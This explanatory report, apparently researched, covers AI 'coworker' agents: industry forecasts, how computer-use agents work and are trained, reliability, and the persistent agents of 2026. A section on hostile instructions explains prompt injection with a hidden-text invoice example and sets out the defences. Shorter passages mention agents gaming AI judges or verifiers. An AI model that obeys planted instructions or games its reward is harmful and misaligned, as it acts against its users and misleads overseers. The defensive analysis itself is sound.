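In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting to roll out agents that "will eventually feel like virtual co-workers". He gave the example of a software engineering agent that would eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need "lots of human supervision and direction", and would be surprisingly bad at some things.

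A firm might hesitate to hire a person described this way, but Altman argued that it could have a thousand or even a million such agents, in every field of office work.

The observations in the title explain why he expected that to be affordable. Altman claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources yields about the same improvement. That alone would discourage investors, since each step costs ten times as much as the one before. But he also claimed that the price of any given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that the economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He gave no figures for the claim about value, though the case for spending ever more depends on it.

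He did give an example of the fall in price. A token cost about 150 times less with GPT-4o in mid-2024 than with GPT-4 in early 2023. That is a much faster fall than his rule of a tenfold drop each year, which would have made tokens only some 20 to 30 times cheaper over that period.

If one virtual engineer costs $1,000 a day to run, a thousand cost $1 million a day. If prices then fall tenfold a year, as the rule predicts, the same thousand would cost $10,000 a day after two years, or $10 each. This assumes that each agent keeps using the same number of tokens, but agents on longer tasks use far more. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use, and the heavy use of agents by OpenAI's researchers in 2026 fits that expectation.

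*Three Observations* is also unusually clear about whose goals the agents would serve. Altman wrote that people's "agency, willfulness, and determination" would become extremely valuable, and he called AGI the biggest lever ever on human willfulness. On this account, people rather than agents would still decide what is worth doing.

### What arrived

The first part of Altman's forecast for 2025 was easy to satisfy, because he said only that people "may see the first" agents join the workforce. OpenAI released agents that could operate a web browser that year, and programmers used coding agents for real work. The second part, about agents materially changing the output of companies, was a proper test. The forecast did badly on it, and a year later Newport was asking why it had failed.

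OpenAI's own figures support him. Until the end of August 2025, Codex accounted for less than a tenth of the average OpenAI employee's token use. That average includes lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers, so Codex may have mattered more to the company's software than the figure suggests. Even so, it is hard to believe that agents were transforming ordinary firms when OpenAI's employees, who had the best access to Codex and presumably the most enthusiasm for it, used it so little.

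By 2026 every department at OpenAI, including Legal and Recruiting, was using Codex as its main AI tool for work. In a sample of individual users outside the company, 80.6% had by May 2026 made at least one request that OpenAI estimated at more than half an hour of human work. A single request is a low bar, and the estimates are OpenAI's own. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 days of agent effort for every day of human labour in its research organisation. That count doesn't show how much of the effort was useful, but an organisation where agents work three times as many hours as the staff has agents in its workforce by any ordinary meaning of the phrase. Altman's forecast of agents joining the workforce looks about a year early for OpenAI itself, and there is no comparable evidence for most companies.

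OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* attributes the slow effect elsewhere to a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This may be partly true, but it is a convenient theory for a company that sells AI, since it puts the problem on the customers' side. A large overhang is also evidence that the agents are not drop-in workers yet, so OpenAI can't really claim that they are ready while also saying that customers have to learn how to get value from them.

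Altman's prediction of an agent that works like a junior engineer has proved much more accurate than the slogan about the workforce. The AI research intern that OpenAI declared finished in September 2026 comes close to his description in the length of its tasks and in how often people have to step in. But Altman gave no date for his prediction, and he expected such agents in every field of knowledge work. The evidence for fields other than coding is much thinner.

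Anthropic can also point to real progress on the virtual collaborator, at least on its technical duties. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing almost all their coding to AI. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is specific.

His co-founder Jack Clark described a wider range of work the same month. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark recalled going for a hike while a group of research agents read papers and compiled reports, each of which would have taken him perhaps a week. He also asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general computer work, to collect the archive of his newsletter and build a search system for it, a job he had been trying to get Claude to do for several years. The agent collected the pages, installed the software, built the search index and made an interface in under an hour. Clark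 noted that a year earlier Claude could do the steps separately but not together.

This is one person's experience, and Clark didn't report checking the research reports in detail. It does show that the agent needed less help getting from one step to the next in 2026 than in 2025. It gives less support to Amodei's promise that the collaborator would talk to coworkers, because the agents Clark described reported only to him.

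Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI systems cannot yet do tasks that take people days or weeks, but could soon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours. Anthropic estimated that the length had been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 12 hours to a 40-hour week in about seven months and to two weeks of work in about eleven, in early 2027. Anthropic likewise wrote that, if the trend holds, AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. However, these are software tasks, with far fewer interruptions and ambiguities than most jobs, and the smart employee in Amodei's definition was also supposed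 to order materials and direct experiments.

The table lists the main statements. The verdicts are judgements as of October 2026, and another reader could reasonably disagree with one or two of them.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | GPT-4 is a tool that does tasks, not jobs | Accurate for GPT-4; no promise about later systems |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Tailored GPTs as the first step in a gradual deployment | Too vague to score; agents followed, but probably by another route |
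| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI that does tasks of hours, days or weeks, possibly as early as 2026 | Hours met for software; weeks not shown; the date was only a possibility |
| January 2025 | Altman | First agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | First half met on a loose reading; second half late |
| January 2025 | Weil, OpenAI | In 2025 ChatGPT will do things in the real world for its users | Met as a product launch |
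| January 2025 | Amodei | A virtual collaborator that codes, tests, writes documents and talks to coworkers | Largely met for coding by early 2026; less clear for the rest |
| February 2025 | Altman | Eventually, a junior virtual engineer for tasks of up to a couple of days, closely supervised | Close to met in software and research; undated |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Too vague to score |
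| November 2025 | Suleyman, Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence, kept within limits | Too vague to score |
| Early 2026 | Microsoft's AI chief | All white-collar work automated within 18 months | Not due until mid-2027 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Tasks that take a person weeks could be possible in 2027 | Not due |

Three of the five dated forecasts are hedged with "may" or "could", and the one forecast that describes an agent's weaknesses has no date. None of the statements about agents in the table gives a date, a type of firm and a measure of output together. A company that gave all three would be taking a real risk of being wrong.

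### Personal and humanist superintelligence

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented his company's plan as an alternative to an AI workforce. He said Meta would build "personal superintelligence", which would help each person pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with an approach he attributed to others in the industry, in which superintelligence is directed centrally towards automating all valuable work and people live on the proceeds.

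The distinction matters politically because a person who owns a capable agent is in a stronger position than one whose employer has replaced them with it. But the two visions may not need different systems. Suppose a self-employed plumber asks a personal superintelligence to collect on unpaid invoices. The system needs the plumber's accounts and email, a memory of which customers have promised to pay, and the ability to keep following up for weeks. A firm's receivables agent needs the same things. If anything, the personal version has the broader assignment, since it may also look after the plumber's health and holidays, and its owner is unlikely to have written down what it must not do.

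OpenAI's leaders now describe their aims much as Zuckerberg described his. In 2026, TechRadar reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". OpenAI likewise says it wants AI to work for people, "helping them pursue their own goals", while remaining subject to human control. The contrast Meta drew with the rest of the industry therefore no longer distinguishes its stated aims from OpenAI's. Both companies also seem to be waiting for better agents. In July 2026 Zuckerberg remarked that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, which he would have had little reason to mind if personal superintelligence didn't depend on them.

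In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence". He wanted very capable AI that serves people and stays within limits, mostly aimed at particular problems such as medical diagnosis, instead of an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. This was quite a change from his earlier proposal to test an AI by whether it could make $1 million. His is the only vision here that treats broad autonomy as something to avoid building, while the others mostly aim to build it and then keep it under control.

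Limiting AI systems' autonomy doesn't necessarily limit how much work they do. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman, expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. The headline may well leave out qualifications, but if it is roughly right, he expected AI to take over all office work within two years of promising to keep it focused on particular problems. He could reconcile the two by dividing the work among many systems, each with its own limits. People could still lose their jobs, but the arrangement would carry less risk of a system pursuing its own goals.

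### A worker to drop in, or a firm to redesign

Microsoft's business products look much like its competitors' agents, but Microsoft differs in expecting firms to redesign work around collaboration between people and agents. It calls firms that do this "Frontier Firms" and warns that "simply deploying agents is not enough". Its examples include forecasts that adapt every hour and sales pitches personalised for each customer. A drop-in remote worker was supposed to make this kind of reorganisation unnecessary.

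In *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, a post on his blog, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that a firm can offload "a task, or even a job", but never its learning. He recommends that a firm keep its accumulated knowledge in systems it owns, so that it can replace the general-purpose model without losing the expertise of a "company veteran". For receivables, the firm's own system would store the knowledge that one customer always pays late in August and another disputes every delivery, and any competent model could use it.

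Aschenbrenner imagined that the remote worker would read a company's documents and become its experienced colleague. In the design on Nadella's blog, the firm keeps the experience and the model is more like agency staff. The model has less to remember and less of a continuing role, and the standing assignment belongs to a system that people can inspect and change. "Without human direction", the essay says, "you have compute running in circles." This arrangement suits Microsoft, which sells the software in which firms would keep their knowledge, but it is also good advice for a customer who doesn't want to depend on one AI developer.

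At OpenAI, Ball (2026) also expects AI to change firms "at a structural level", as Industrial Revolution technologies did when railways gave rise to the modern company run by professional managers. His post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, launched a blog for the company's Strategic Futures team, where posts give their writers' opinions and not OpenAI's position. The team worries about who will hold power once governments and businesses need fewer people. Its principles include that human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, and that any high-stakes action by an AI system should be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation under human control.

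If Ball is right, the drop-in worker may only be a transitional product. A firm in 2026 can try to use an agent as a faster clerk, much as early factory owners could have tried to run a railway as a larger workshop, but firms that reorganise would gain more. The need to reorganise would help explain why capable agents have had so little visible effect on most firms' output. It also makes Altman's forecast for 2025 look wrong about how the change would happen as well as when, because reorganising a firm takes years, while a new employee can join in a week.

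OpenAI's commercial platform for companies, Frontier, gives each agent suitable guardrails and access to data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’* (2026). The need for a separate product to deploy agents suggests that they cannot yet simply be dropped into a firm. This is weaker evidence than Microsoft's call for redesign, because human employees also need a personnel department, a building pass and a set of permissions.

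### From tool to coworker

The words developers used for their products changed faster than the products did. In 2023 Altman used the word "tool". In January 2025 Amodei introduced a virtual collaborator as an assistant that one person uses, but he also described it talking to that person's colleagues, which put it between a tool and a coworker. A month later Altman said he expected agents to eventually "feel like" coworkers. By February 2026 OpenAI was calling the agents it sold "AI coworkers". It later described its plans for business customers as putting AI to work across a whole company, "not just individual copilots and assistants".

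In *Three Observations*, Altman still called AGI "in some sense" just another tool, like electricity or the transistor, a few paragraphs before he introduced virtual coworkers. Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, a summary of a talk he gave to the investment firm, reports that he expected the progression from assistants to agents to full applications to feel continuous. If so, the tool did not become a coworker on any particular day, and the new name is partly marketing. But it also reflects a real difference, because people tell a coworker what they want done instead of directing each step as they would with a tool.

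Neither word implies that the system has aims of its own. In almost every statement in the record, people supply the goals, as with Amodei's employee who is given tasks and OpenAI's promise about people's own goals. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI companies "certainly want to train AI systems to follow human instructions", with exceptions for dangerous or illegal requests. He worried that this training, which he compared to growing something rather than building it, doesn't reliably work. In their public statements, the leaders have described a system that chooses its own goals as a failure they fear, and have not promised to build one.

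The clearest exception is Clark, in his personal newsletter. He calls his agents a synthetic mind, a fleet of minds and "loyal colleagues", in sharp contrast to "a tool, not a creature". He looks ahead to agents that work "increasingly of their own free will", guided by a general impression of his personality and goals, and "for my ends and theirs". The passage is literary, with genies and gods in it, and is not Anthropic's product plan. His practical next step is much more modest. He intends to build "lieutenant" agents that assign work to the others while he sleeps, and these would still work from a list of things he wants.

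## How do computer-use and browser agents work?

An AI coworker has to use the software a firm already has, and much of that software works only through a screen, mouse and keyboard. Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released agents that operate software this way. These agents run the same kind of loop that Bolin described for Codex, but the model usually receives a picture of the screen instead of the output of a command. They can reach almost any program a person can use. The early ones were slow and unreliable on long tasks, and hostile text on a web page could make them act against their users' interests.

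### From screenshot to click

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to find the overdue invoices in the firm's accounting program. The harness sends the model this request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a certain point, typing some text or scrolling. The harness carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the model chooses the next action. According to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), the loop ends when the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety check stops it. OpenAI's model also writes out its reasoning before each action. OpenAI reported in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) that this helps the model keep track of its steps and adapt to unexpected events.

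The model returns the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a click, and the harness performs the click. Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels accurately to produce these coordinates. Without that skill, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the model has difficulty giving mouse commands.

The harness usually shrinks the screenshot before sending it, so it must also convert the coordinates the model returns. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends 1280 by 720 pixels as a starting point for Claude 4.6 models. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the harness must multiply each coordinate by 1.5, so that a click the model places at (640, 400) lands at (960, 600). Without this step, the agent misses nearly everything it aims at. Shrinking the screenshot also loses detail. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution screen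 may be only about 5 pixels wide in the image the model receives.

The model sees the screen only as a series of screenshots, which Anthropic compared to a flipbook, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between them. Some drop-down menus don't show up in browser screenshots, so an agent that seems unable to use a menu may not be able to see it.

Each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, and Anthropic warns that well under 100 screenshots can fill a context window of 200,000 tokens. The harness therefore discards old screenshots and, on longer tasks, compacts the history into a summary, much as Codex does. Anthropic's suggested prompt for the summary gives the most emphasis to copying the user's instructions word for word, because an agent drifts from its task when those instructions are no longer in its context.

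### Pixels, page structure and connectors

A web page also has an underlying structure that lists its text, links, buttons and form fields. An agent that reads this structure can find the "Send" button by name instead of working out where it is on the screen. Many applications also have a programming interface, or API, through which other software can request data. A connector gives the agent access to the API, so the agent doesn't need to use the page at all.

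The table compares the three routes. The ratings are rough, since much depends on the application.

| Route | Coverage | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Any program a person can see and use | Slowest, with a new image for almost every action | Suffers from small targets, scaling errors and missed pop-ups |
| Page structure | Web pages, especially those with well-labelled buttons and fields | Faster, because text is lighter than images | Survives a change of layout but depends on good labels |
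| Connectors | Only the applications and functions that somebody has connected | Fastest, since one request can return a whole list | High for what the connector supports |

A good agent combines several ways of using a computer. Google's Project Mariner, a prototype from December 2024, read both the pixels and the elements of a page, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. OpenAI later gave its ChatGPT agent a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for running commands, and connectors to applications such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that the agent could check a calendar through an API, read long texts in the text browser, and reserve the visual browser for sites designed for people.

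A connector to the accounting system could return the whole list of overdue invoices at once, while an agent working from pixels would have to scroll through it page by page. But the connectors in ChatGPT agent were read-only at first. The agent could summarise an inbox through a connector, but the user had to log in through the browser before it could take any action in the account.

A remote worker most needs to be able to use all the software a job requires. A firm might keep its ledger in an old desktop program with no API, check deliveries on a haulier's website behind a login, and look up payments at its bank. A human clerk can use all three on the first day. Anthropic wrote that developers had until then made "tools fit the model", by building special environments for AI, and could now make "the model fit the tools". This is the technical basis of the "drop-in" claim, because nobody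 has to write an integration for each program before the agent can start.

The claim was only partly true of the early products. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, it told website owners in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that they could help the agent by adding ARIA tags, labels that describe the parts of a page to assistive software such as screen readers. Adding them is a small job, but it is an example of what Aschenbrenner called "schlep", and the website's owner has to do it for somebody else's agent.

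### How developers train these agents

Training often begins with imitation. The model learns to reproduce the actions in recorded workflows, which pair each screen with the action taken on it. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of one such agent, reports that this stage produces a model that can recognise interfaces and follow workflows it has seen. Recordings of skilled users are less useful for teaching an agent to recover when something goes wrong, because they contain few examples of it.

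In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. It tries the same task several times, and a program called a verifier scores each attempt. For example, if success scores 1, failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts to record a customer's payment succeed, the average score is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. These differences, usually after some rescaling, determine how strongly training encourages or discourages the actions in each attempt. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard. NorthCUA's developers used a method of this kind, called GRPO, to train one model on desktop and web tasks together.

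An agent that practised on live websites would place real orders and send real emails, so developers build imitation sites for training. *CUA-Gym* (2026) presents 32,112 training tasks in 110 environments, drawing on a collection of mock web applications. AI agents write each task's instruction, starting state and scoring program together, then revise them until the program can distinguish the starting state from a correctly finished one. Models trained on these tasks also improved on WebArena, a set of browser tasks outside the training data.

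Anthropic had seen something similar in 2024, on a much smaller scale. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and Claude's skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected. Anthropic gave no figures, but its finding and the CUA-Gym result together suggest that an agent can learn to use software in general, including programs it wasn't trained on.

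The usual reward measures whether the task is complete at the end. For a payment, the verifier might check that £400 now appears against the right invoice. An agent would receive the full reward even if it first posted the money to the wrong customer and then corrected the mistake, or if it damaged another customer's record in a way the verifier didn't check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) makes this criticism of several leading training methods, which concentrate on success and give the model little guidance on recognising risk.

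Many office tasks have no end state that a program can check. For example, a reminder letter should be firm without offending a good customer, but no database field records whether it is. *OSReward* (2026) notes that programs that check end states are written by hand for each task, and examines AI judges that could score whole attempts instead. Judges would widen the range of tasks available for training, but an agent might learn to do what the judge scores highly, which may differ from what the firm wants.

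Companies also train agents in how to behave. OpenAI trained its model to ask before it places an order or sends an email, and Anthropic rewards Claude for refusing hostile instructions in simulated web pages. All of these rewards depend on how well the agent does a task someone else set. They encourage it to find ways around obstacles, which is the first grade of goal-directedness, but none is given for choosing its own task.

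A customer can also show a finished agent how to do a job without retraining it. In Anthropic's Teach Mode, the user records a workflow, and Claude receives the screenshots and steps as part of its prompt. Anthropic suggests three settings for developers who build something similar. A strict agent follows the steps exactly and stops if the screen has changed too much, an adaptive one adjusts to small changes, and a goal-oriented one treats the recording as hints for reaching the result. Anthropic recommends the strict setting, which is close to a fixed script, for work where the exact sequence matters for compliance, and the adaptive setting for most other uses. At least in this feature, the customer partly chooses how goal-directed the agent is.

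### Why small errors add up

Following up on a single invoice can take a hundred clicks and keystrokes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Small changes in per-step reliability make a large difference. At 99.9% per step, the agent would succeed about 90% of the time, and at 95%, less than 1% of the time.

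The odds are much better if the agent checks its work. Suppose it looks at the screen after each step, notices nine out of ten of its errors and gets one more try, again with a 99% chance of success. A step now fails for good in two cases:

- The agent makes an error and misses it: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- The agent notices the error, but the second try fails too: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009.

The total chance of failure is 0.00109 per step, so the agent would finish a 100-step task about 90% of the time (0.99891^100). Almost all of the improvement comes from noticing errors. An agent that noticed only half of its errors would finish about 60% of the time.

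Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, a guide for developers, recommends telling the model to evaluate each step, try again if it went wrong, and move on only after confirming that it worked. The drawback is that every action then needs its own screenshot and decision. Anthropic has since experimented with letting Claude send several actions at once. This saves time, but if the first click misses, the remaining actions still run, even though the screen is not in the state Claude expected. Anthropic therefore suggests batching steps that don't depend on one another, such as filling in several fields of a form.

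An agent could also repeat the whole task. If each attempt independently has a 37% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 75% of the time. This helps only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed ones did no harm. For example, an agent that tries three times to pay a supplier might pay it three times.

In practice, errors are not independent. OpenAI published small trials of Operator, its first browser agent, with ten attempts at each task. Operator created a seven-product shopping list in a to-do application all ten times. If each attempt took 40 steps, with a 99% chance of success at each step and no corrections, the chance of ten successes in a row would have been about 2%. Either Operator was more reliable than that on simple steps, or it was correcting its mistakes.

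Yet in ten attempts at each task, the same agent succeeded only four times at formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor and three times at finding a townhouse in Seattle that met a list of requirements. It found a concert hall in London three times, but eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and a hint about the site's filters. Ten attempts are too few for precise rates, but the failures seem to come more from unfamiliar software and unclear requests than from random slips, so an agent that fails once will often fail again in the same way. A firm would learn more by trying an agent on its own accounting program than from any average reliability figure.

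Emails, payments and deletions have to be checked before the agent acts, because a check afterwards comes too late. In 2024, for example, while Anthropic's staff were recording a demonstration, Claude accidentally clicked to stop the recording and lost all the footage.

### The products of 2024 and 2025

Anthropic was the first of the three to offer general screen control. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* announced the public beta on 22 October 2024. The tool was for developers, who had to supply the software around the model. Claude couldn't yet drag or zoom, and during one coding demonstration it switched from the task to browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

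Google's Project Mariner brought the idea to testers in the Chrome browser that December. *Google’s latest AI will change the way we use the internet forever* (Cuthbertson, 2024) called this kind of tool a fundamental shift in how people interact with the internet. MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* reported that Google admitted Mariner was slow and not always accurate. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the active tab, and it took close to 12 minutes on its demonstration task.

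Operator, released in January 2025, let US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan hand over a task without setting anything up. It had more restrictions than its predecessors. It declined banking transactions and required the user to watch while it worked on email sites. Its model scored 38.1% on a benchmark of general computer tasks, a record at the time, compared with 72.4% for humans. However, in one of OpenAI's published examples from that benchmark, the prompt included the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation", so the score may describe a less supervised agent than the one customers got.

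Many users gave Operator research questions that were better suited to deep research, another OpenAI product. In July 2025 OpenAI combined the two in ChatGPT agent, which had its own virtual computer. The agent could download a file, change it with a typed command and view the result in the browser without losing the context of the task. Users could interrupt it to change the instructions, or schedule a finished task to repeat every week. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got 40 messages a month, too few to use the agent for full-time work.

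In October 2025, Google released a version of Gemini 2.5 made for computer use. Google DeepMind said the model was fast and accurate in web browsers but not yet optimised for controlling a whole desktop. Google's own teams were already using it to test the interfaces of new software. In June 2026, Google built computer use into its main Flash model, so developers no longer needed a separate model for it (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*).

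Two weeks after Google's model, OpenAI released Atlas, which put its agent inside the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in to websites. The agent could therefore access more of the user's accounts than ChatGPT agent could by default, but it could do less on the computer because it couldn't run code, download files or open other applications.

Reviewers were unimpressed with the polish of Atlas's agent mode and with how long it could work. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* predicted that it would probably need a few more model upgrades to work as advertised. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, which might be long enough to look up one customer's invoice but not forty. OpenAI has since stopped supporting Atlas and claims that a newer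 product, ChatGPT Work, can work on a project for hours.

### Hostile instructions and the need to ask

An agent reads whatever is on the page, including text that strangers put there. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an agent will follow them instead of its user's. For example, a customer who owes money might send a document with white text on a white background that tells any AI reading it to mark the invoice as paid. A clerk using an agent to process the document wouldn't see the hidden text, but the model would receive it in the same prompt as the clerk's request and have to work out which to follow.

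*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) called indirect prompt injection the main new threat to all browsers with agents. In this attack, malicious instructions reach the agent through content it reads. Ordinary phishing has to fool a person, but an injection only has to fool the model, which may have access to the person's email, files and bank account.

Developers responded to prompt injection with several layers of defence, because none is reliable alone. They train models to recognise injections and run separate programs that scan pages for them. In an early internal test, OpenAI found that Operator's model recognised every attack but one. On the open web, however, an attacker can keep trying until an attack works.

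Google's design for Chrome assumes that a page may have misled the main model. Before each action, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal and can veto it if not. The critic receives a description of the action but never the page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome is also meant to restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task, with one list of sites it may read and another of sites where it may click or type. The first version tracked only the second list.

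The critic would probably stop an invoice agent from sending the customer list to an outside address. It might be less likely to stop the agent from falsely marking an invoice as paid, since marking invoices as paid is a normal part of the job and the critic has less information about the case than the main model.

Anthropic calls human approval before irreversible actions the single most effective protection against prompt injection, and every company here made some use of it. Mariner requested confirmation before buying anything. According to Google's *Computer use*, developers who use Gemini receive some proposed actions with a label that marks them as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation. Chrome's agent requests confirmation before opening a banking site or signing in with a saved password, and it tries to do the same before sending a message or making a payment.

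Confirmations guard against mistakes as well as attacks, but they reduce the agent's autonomy, and a clerk who has approved thirty good reminders in a row may stop reading them. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the agent could ask its user for guidance and, in some cases, continue without a reply.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards in Atlas would not stop every attack. It suggested that worried users run the agent in logged-out mode, where it can't act on websites on their behalf. In that mode, the agent can't open a firm's online ledger or send a reminder from the firm's email account, so the safest setting also prevents it from doing most of a clerk's job.

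## What makes the persistent agents of 2026 different?

The browser agents of 2024 and 2025 mostly worked on one task and then stopped until someone typed another prompt. During 2026, developers gave agents computers that stay on, memory that lasts between conversations, and ways to start work without a new prompt. A manager can now tell an agent to keep receivables low and leave it running for weeks. Most of these products were still previews or limited releases in late November 2026, and they lack several things that a remote employee has. But users can give them broader assignments than they could give earlier agents, and the developers' main safeguard, asking a person to approve risky actions, does little to limit how broad those assignments are.

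### A loop around the loop

A persistent agent needs an outer loop around the one Bolin described, to restart it whenever there is more to do. In outline, the harness stores the user's assignment and waits for a trigger, such as a set time or a new email. It then builds a prompt from the assignment, the relevant memories and whatever has changed, and the model works until it has nothing left to do for now. The harness saves a record of the run and waits for the next trigger. The model can be the same one that answers questions in an ordinary chat.

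An agent's trigger affects how quickly it responds and what it can detect. An agent that checks a firm's inbox every four hours reads a customer's reply two hours late on average, while one that starts when an email arrives reads it at once. No email arrives when a customer misses a payment, so the agent needs a scheduled check to find it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, released on 9 July, can perform an action once, repeat it on a schedule or after an event, or watch for changes over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

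kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-сотрудника — Gemini agent* (2026) lists four types of memory in Google's Gemini agent. For the invoices, session memory would hold the case the agent is working on. Semantic memory would hold facts about documents and people, such as which customer disputes every delivery. Procedural memory would hold methods the agent has learned, such as how to export the ledger, and episodic memory would record what it has already done. A standing assignment depends heavily on episodic memory, because without it the agent might send a customer the same reminder every morning.

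The outer loop also needs a machine that is always on, so developers run the agent on a virtual machine in the cloud, usually with its own browser. The agent can then keep working after the user closes their laptop. This setup also protects the user's computer from the agent's mistakes, but not the email and business accounts the user has connected to the agent.

For larger jobs, one agent can delegate to others. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) reported that Google's agent creates "temporary, job-specific agents, each with their own identity", which can work together over several days. Given forty overdue invoices, the agent might assign each disputed one to a separate sub-agent and collect the results. Each sub-agent would have only one customer's correspondence in its context window, and the main agent would have to keep track of the whole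 job.

Developers advertise thousands of connections to other applications, but the number matters less than whether each connection lets the agent make changes or only read. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector could not send email or manage calendars until July, and an administrator had to turn these features on. Its access to Microsoft Teams remained read-only.

### How Anthropic assembled Claude Cowork

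Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show these parts arriving one at a time in a single product. When Claude Cowork launched on 12 January, it ran in an isolated virtual machine on the user's Mac. It handled tasks with a clear end, such as turning screenshots into a list of expenses or renaming the files in a messy downloads folder, both examples from Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026). Users chose which folders and services it could access, and it asked before deleting or moving files, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Cowork Turns Claude Into Hands-On Collaborator*.

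Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork in February. In March, subscribers got a persistent thread, a continuing conversation for managing Cowork's tasks from a phone. In July, Anthropic began running sessions in the cloud, so scheduled tasks could run even when all of the user's devices were offline. In August, memory began to work across Cowork and ordinary chats. By then, less than eight months after launch, Cowork had most of the parts of a persistent agent.

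Each addition has an obvious commercial reason. People want their work to continue when they close their laptops, and they don't want to explain the same project twice. Anthropic could build a system capable of taking on a standing assignment by removing these inconveniences one at a time, without first deciding that it wanted a more goal-directed system.

### Agents with a place on the staff

For companies, the harder problem was fitting an agent into an organisation. On 5 February, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a platform on which firms build and manage "AI coworkers". OpenAI modelled the platform on how firms take on people, with onboarding, institutional knowledge, feedback, and access to the right systems within set limits (OpenAI, 2026). Each AI coworker has its own identity and permissions, and builds memories from past work.

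OpenAI promised that customers would not have to move to new systems or convert their data, which is close to the definition of "drop-in". It also offered to send its own engineers to work beside the customer's staff, which is support that a new employee doesn't normally come with. The example OpenAI described in most detail was valuable work, but it consisted of bounded tasks. AI coworkers read logs, documents and code to find out why a hardware test had failed, which cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes.

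ChatGPT Work came closer to doing an ongoing job. OpenAI said it could work on a project for hours, and suggested that finance teams use it to close the monthly accounts. The head of enterprise marketing at Zapier, a software company, used it to build a system that reviews thousands of sales leads a month, finds where follow-ups broke down and produces a weekly report. The marketing head still designed the system and decided what it should look for.

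Microsoft put its agent inside the applications where office workers already talk to each other. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Scout agent opens a new category of always-on Autopilots* (2026) described the first version, Scout, in June. Scout was built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and it scheduled meetings, prepared materials and pointed out stalled decisions. In September Microsoft renamed it Autopilot and presented it as a digital coworker with its own name, role and goal, according to Dawn.fi's *Microsoft esitteli uudenlaisen tekoälyagentin* (2026). Some US customers got early access on 17 November.

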